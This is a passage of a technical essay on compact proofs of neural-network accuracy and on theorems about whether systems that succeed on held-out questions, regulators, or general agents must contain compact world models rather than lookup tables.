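On the same scale, a number's attention score rises by about 7 each time the number increases by 1. An allowance of 97 therefore cancels the difference in score between any two numbers less than about 14 apart, even though the real noise is harmless. This is why the last proof in the earlier table guarantees only 31.6%.

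Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up. If they are right, there may be no short proof of a network's accuracy even when its mechanism is simple and correctly understood. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up certainty. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross describes projects that instead retrain networks to suppress the noise.

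### Addition by rectangles

Unlike most transformers, the networks that pick the largest number have no nonlinear layer between attention and output. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied this layer in networks that add modulo 59. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its 512 units turn one into the other.

The units fall into groups, each with its own frequency k. A unit responds to a cosine of a + b shifted by an angle φ, its phase, and outputs zero when the cosine is negative. Its effect on the score of answer c is another cosine, shifted by almost exactly 2φ. With w = 2πk/59, the sum over a group approximates the integral

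∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

taken over a full turn. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit supplies one rectangle in the usual approximation of an area under a curve. The height of the rectangle is the curve's value at the unit's phase, and the unit's weights set its width.

The integral gives a proof that doesn't require running the layer on any input. The curve's slope is at most 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the unit's phase. Adding these limits gives one error bound that holds for all a, b and c. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of weights.

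In the main network, the actual error was between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The proved limits were between 48% and 70%. Anything below 100% is non-vacuous, but these limits are still more than ten times the actual error. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and Yip and colleagues found no way to show with little computation how far these errors cancel. The pattern also held in many other networks. They trained 151, of which 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit, and for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks the actual errors were below 10%. The proofs limit the error of one layer but don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

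### Testing rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations. Their task is to combine two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 input pairs. The proof works as follows:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
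2. It computes the margin by which the idealized network's right answer beats every wrong one. The explanation implies a symmetry that makes this margin the same for all pairs, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it limits how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this distance.

A wrong explanation can loosen the bound but can't produce a false guarantee, because the real network is always part of the comparison.

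The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and practically nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not match their explanation. Some, for instance, lacked part of the structure that produces the symmetry. An earlier explanation of the same task gave vacuous bounds for every network, although intervention experiments had not contradicted it.

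A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose or vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it. The earlier explanation did identify real properties of the networks, and the paper's translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

### Short weights and short proofs

A network can have a short description but no short proof of its accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose someone fills a table for addition modulo 113 with a pseudorandom generator, tries a billion seeds, and keeps the table with the most right answers. That table would have about 180 right answers out of 12,769, compared with an average of 113. The generator and a 30-bit seed describe the table completely, but the shortest known way to prove that it has 180 right answers is to produce the rows and check them.

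A network that adds correctly could also contain a million random weights whose output it multiplies by zero. Those weights probably can't be compressed much, but a proof that the network adds correctly can skip them because of the zero. A code that only has to reproduce the network's answers could skip them too, so the gap between proof length and description length is smaller when the description is allowed to change the weights.

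The two kinds of shortness also give different guarantees for the same network. A network that finds the largest of four numbers has 8,300 weights, which take about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. With 384,000 training examples, the tighter form of the Occam bound guarantees an accuracy of about 61% at 95% confidence, without any account of how the network works. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% without using the training data. As with the earlier bounds, a held-out test would usually give a tighter estimate, so someone who only wants to know the accuracy has little reason to write a compact proof.

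### How far the method has scaled

Compact proofs remain practical as the number of inputs grows. Checking by brute force that a network finds the largest of twenty numbers would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. But the networks were tiny, and larger ones are much harder to handle because their mechanisms are harder to understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a network's mechanism, but the published examples concern small networks on mathematical tasks.

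*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks for modular addition, built from square and cosine waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of units goes to infinity. Applying the proof to a trained network would still require a bound on how far that network is from the idealized one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification software to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees that hold over ranges of inputs, but acknowledges that such software remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

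Another obstacle is writing the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes to derive them from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity of several layers with one shared set of features, but it leaves the formal proof for one of its examples to later work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that funded the original project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It treats compact proofs as a step towards mathematical explanations that don't have to be proofs.

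## Arguments from held-out success to a compact internal model

A compact proof starts from a network's weights. Someone who has only a system's answers, and wants to conclude that it contains a compact model of the task, needs a three-step argument:

1. A system that answers many new questions correctly is not guessing.
2. A system that succeeds without guessing has a short description.
3. A system with a short description has model-like structure, meaning internal parts that correspond to the regularities of the task and serve for many inputs.

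### From correct answers to no guessing

Suppose a system correctly answers 100 yes-or-no questions that were not in its training data. A lookup table that guesses at random on every input it has not stored would do this with probability 2^(−100), or about 1 in 10^30. With 113 possible answers per question, as in the running example, the probability is about 1 in 10^205. Even if someone tried a billion such tables on the yes-or-no questions and reported only the best one, the chance of a perfect score would stay below 1 in 10^21.

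A table can do better than a coin toss when one answer is more common than the other. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", a table that answers "no" whenever it finds no entry gets all 100 right about once in 38,000 tries. If 99% are "no", it does so 37% of the time. The coin-toss comparison also requires the questions to be independent. If they are ten questions, each in ten slightly different wordings, a table that gives the same guess for every wording of a question gets all 100 right about once in a thousand tries.

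A perfect score doesn't rule out a small amount of guessing. A system that guesses between two equally likely answers on 5.9% of new questions and gets the rest right still has a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly. Other systems, such as the complete table of sums or a nearest-neighbour learner that stores all its data, never guess and still contain no short rule.

### From success to a short description

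The Occam bound lets us infer low risk from a short description, but the reverse inference needs a further assumption that the learner prefers short hypotheses. In the exact form of this assumption, a hypothesis of L bits has probability 2^(−L) before the data arrive. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, derives what this prior implies for programs. The data eliminate every program with a wrong output and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so among the programs that fit, each extra bit halves the probability.

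Suppose a learner draws its hypothesis at random with these probabilities from those that fit the training sample. In the running example, we can compare the 200-bit rule with all the complete tables, which assign an arbitrary answer to each of the 12,769 pairs. To favour the tables, we can give them nearly all of the prior probability, spread evenly. Each new training pair then eliminates 112 of every 113 remaining tables.

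| Different training pairs | Odds that the learner returns the rule rather than a table |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 2^200 |
| 10 | 1 to 2^132 |
| 30 | 24 to 1 |
| 100 | 2^482 to 1 |
| 3,309 | 2^22,368 to 1 |

The rule becomes more likely than the table at 30 pairs, though it would take 200 if the answers were yes or no. Below these thresholds, a preference for short descriptions favours the table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* similarly remarks that a table may be the shorter program when a system has to handle only a few inputs.

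The conclusion of this calculation depends almost entirely on its premise. Given the premise, a learner with 3,309 pairs almost certainly returns the rule, even without a held-out test to confirm it. The test is useful to someone who doubts the premise. A learner that chose uniformly at random among all the tables that fit would get each new sum right once in 113 times. So 100 correct new sums favour a learner that finds the rule over one with no preference by about 2^682 to 1. But they don't favour it over a learner with some other preference that suits the task. For example, a nearest-neighbour learner, which tends to give similar inputs the same answer, would also pass with a suitable similarity measure.

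The premise is also weaker than it sounds, because long hypotheses that are individually improbable can be numerous enough to have substantial probability together. For example, the 200-bit rule could have one wrong exception added at a pair outside the training set. Naming the pair and its wrong answer takes about 20.5 more bits, but there are more than a million such hypotheses. Together they are about 0.74 times as probable as the rule, before counting the bits needed to signal that an exception follows. The learner would therefore often return the rule with a few wrong exceptions, which a test of 100 questions would rarely find. A learner that always returned the shortest hypothesis would avoid this, but finding it is usually infeasible.

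Mingard and colleagues found a preference for simple functions in small untrained networks, though they measured the simplicity of the networks' outputs, not of their weights. When rare cases don't follow from common ones, Feldman's theorem implies that a near-optimal learner stores the rare cases, so very high accuracy on such data suggests that the model has a long description.

### Ruling out a table by its size

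Suppose that we do know that a system's program is short. Harwood's argument then shows that it is not a lookup table, provided that it has answered enough questions correctly. The general form of his bound also covers tables with repeated entries. Suppose a table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs, and the i-th different entry occurs n_i times. If its codeword has l_i bits, the table takes the sum of n_i·l_i bits. Minimizing this sum under Kraft's inequality gives l_i = log₂(m/n_i), so common entries get short codewords, and the smallest possible table has

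L_min = Σ n_i log₂(m/n_i) = m·H bits,

where H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits per entry under the best code.

Harwood's example is a million-bit program that seems to append a thousand zeros to any string. If all inputs and outputs differ, a lookup table for 31,500 inputs has to store 63,000 different strings, which already takes a million bits. So about 31,500 correct answers rule out a lookup table. Questions with varied answers rule it out sooner, because repeated answers take little space to store.

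For the 12,769 sums, Harwood's bound is about 286,800 bits. But the complete table takes only 87,087 bits, because it leaves out the inputs. A 100,000-bit program would be below the bound and could still store every sum. The bound therefore applies only to tables that store a codeword for each input, and a safe test has to use 87,087 bits instead.

One reader of the post asked about a program that first shortens its input, for example by taking the remainder after division by the table's length, and then looks up the result. Harwood answered with the function (x mod 10)², which a program can compute by finding x mod 10 and looking up the square in a table with ten rows. This program has a fixed length and is right for every x, so Harwood counts it as actually computing the function. This seems right, since the remainder step uses the fact that only the last digit matters and leaves the table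 only ten cases. Harwood agreed that ruling out a table anywhere inside a program would depend on the number of different outputs. Modular addition has only 113, which take about 771 bits to list, so size can rarely rule out a small internal table.

Another reader objected that whether a program is a table or an algorithm almost never matters compared with which algorithm it is, and that nearly all real programs mix the two. Harwood had already argued that the difference matters when possible inputs far outnumber the bits in the program, because a table must then fail on some of them, while a program that computes the function doesn't. He called the reader's points fair and saw no substantive disagreement. Harwood and the reader both seem correct. Excluding a table removes one way to fail on untested inputs, but the program could still follow a wrong rule, such as ordinary addition without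 the subtraction.

### Short programs without a model

A short program that isn't a lookup table can still lack the structure that people hope to find. One example is a pseudorandom function, which turns an input and a secret seed into an answer that looks like a coin toss. With a 128-bit seed, a program of a few thousand bits can answer yes or no for each of the 2^64 possible 64-bit inputs, and it is always right if the task's answers come from this function. The program applies the same mixing steps to every input, but similar inputs have unrelated answers, and nobody has found a practical way to predict new answers of well-tested functions from old ones. One could call the program a model, since it matches the source of the data exactly. But it has no intermediate results like the sums or angles in the modular-addition networks, which someone could use to explain an answer.

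Brute-force search is another example. To divide a by b modulo 113, a program can try every c from 0 to 112 and return the one for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a. The program is short and always right if b isn't 0, but it has no rule for division. When a reader raised this kind of program under Harwood's post, Harwood replied that checking an answer requires having calculated it. The reader responded that a program may have a rule for checking an answer but none for finding it. That seems correct, since this program only multiplies. Whether it contains a model depends on the regularity in question. It represents multiplication, and its search resembles the one Wentworth wants to find in agents, but it has no compact account of division.

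The description may also be short only because it describes how to make the system rather than how the system works. For example, two loops around `(a+b)%113` print the complete table of sums, so a few hundred bits are enough to specify a table that takes 87,087 bits to store and still works by looking up answers.

Trained networks can have short descriptions for the same reason. After 1,400 training steps, Nanda and colleagues' network had memorized its training answers and failed on new pairs. On the same hardware, someone could rebuild its weights exactly from the training script, the random seeds, the rule that generates the sums, and the number of steps. A 5,000-character script would take roughly 40,000 bits, compared with 7.3 million for the raw weights. For a larger modulus, the script would hardly change, while the number of memorized answers could grow a thousandfold. So the third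 step of the argument needs a description of the mechanism as it runs, which the shortest possible description doesn't provide.

### The good regulator theorem and its repair

Other theorems derive a model from good performance without counting the bits in a hypothesis. The best known is the good regulator theorem, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their setting, a regulator observes the system's state and acts, and the state and action together determine an outcome. They call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome and uses no needless randomness.

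Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) goes through the proof. Suppose one state occurs a third of the time, and in that state the regulator tosses a coin between an action that leads to outcome A and one that leads to B. All other states lead to A. The outcome's entropy is then 0.65 bits, and always choosing the action that leads to A reduces it to zero. In general, moving probability from one outcome to another that is already at least as likely lowers the entropy, so a good regulator always produces the same outcome in a given state. If it also avoids needless randomness, it always takes the same action in that state.

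The theorem therefore proves only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. A lookup table from states to actions meets this definition of a model, as does a regulator that always takes the same action, if that action is best. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would also count as a good regulator, because the theorem's criterion is a predictable outcome, whatever its value.

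In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version of the theorem. Whenever an agent performs a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. The model is part of the observer's interpretation, so a lookup table that regulates well can also be interpreted as having one.

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds conditions that determine what the regulator must store. Information arrives in two parts, and the regulator must summarize the first part in a memory before it sees the second. The theorem assumes that the regulator makes optimal decisions and that the memory holds as little information as possible. It also assumes that whenever two versions of the first part imply different probabilities for the system's state, some second part calls for different decisions. The memory must then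 correspond one to one with the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states, given the first part.

To apply this theorem, we can add a third number to the running example. A system sees a and b, writes a memory, then sees c and must return the sum of all three modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, but an optimal system with the smallest memory distinguishes only 113 cases, one for each value of a + b modulo 113. Its memory must encode that value, possibly with different labels, which takes 6.8 bits instead of the 13.6 needed to store the pair.

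A table that keeps the whole pair until c arrives violates the condition on memory. But a table with 12,769 rows could assign each pair to one of 113 memory states, and a second table could combine that state with c. So Wentworth's theorem determines what the system stores between the two parts, but not how the system computes it.

### Shared information between a regulator and the world

Ruffini defines a model by shared information. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest program that produces X. A regulator R contains a model of a world W if K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) is positive, meaning that having the regulator shortens the description of the world. A table of the world's behaviour qualifies, because it shares information with the world.

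Ruffini compares the world's output with the regulator switched on and off. Suppose the output's shortest description is Δ bits shorter with the regulator on. Then, given the observed output, any particular pair of world and regulator has probability at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), where M is the number of bits the two share. Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, a regulator that shares little information with the world is exponentially unlikely.

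That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the bound limits the probability of each pair, and there can be very many pairs that share little. For example, a machine might play a million bits of stored random noise unless someone presses its off switch. One regulator presses the switch, and another stores the same noise and cancels it. Both produce silence, so Δ is about a million bits in each case. The switch-presser takes only a few bits to describe, so it can't share more than that with the machine. Yet the shortest description of either pair has to include the noise once, so the prior doesn't make the noise-canceller more probable than the switch-presser. Ruffini acknowledges that a simple output alone doesn't prove shared information, but comparing the output with and without the regulator doesn't prove it either.

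### Agents that meet many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model more strictly. Their environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities with limited error. They assume an agent that sees the whole state, doesn't choose its actions at random, and accepts goals made of up to n sub-goals, achieving each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

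The proof extracts the probabilities by posing either-or goals. To find the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, one asks the agent to perform a in s many times, and to have it lead to s′ either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these options with its first action. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows how often it would reach s′. The error of the estimate is at most

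√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 10%, the error bound is 6.8 percentage points, and it shrinks as n grows. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals give no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agent failed completely on some goals.

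*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, and shows that competence on a smaller set of goals is enough.

A lookup table satisfies the definition used by Richens and colleagues. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it recovers the same probabilities from a table of those choices as from an agent that plans. They acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

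Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes low average regret over a collection of bets instead of competence on every goal. Regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the agent bets on or against it. Always betting on it wins 90% of the time. An agent with 5% regret on this bet can bet against the event at most 5.6% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore nearly always pick the likelier side when the odds are clear.

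When an agent sees only part of the state, two histories can end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets. An agent whose memory is identical after both must lose on one of them. If the tests include enough such histories, low average regret therefore requires memory that distinguishes them. Nayebi emphasizes that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test. Simple bets also reveal only part of what the agent would need in other situations, since it bets the same way on an event with a 60% chance as on one with a 90% chance. Having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different odds recovers the probability itself.

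Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism sufficient to determine the probabilities of the tested events. A table that lists each history with its probabilities also meets this definition.

None of these theorems about agents limits the length of the agent's program, and adding a limit can change the result. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per question, Richens and colleagues' method has to find 2,000 probabilities and try 51 values of k for each. Storing every first choice separately takes 102,000 bits. But for an optimal agent, the choices for each probability change only once as k increases, so a program can store just the value of k where they change. That takes about 5.7 bits per probability, or 11,400 bits for all of them, and dividing the stored value by 50 gives approximately the probability. Compressing the table in this obvious way therefore turns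 it into a world model. An agent with room for only 50,000 bits couldn't store the choices one by one, although the theorem doesn't rule out other ways of compressing them.
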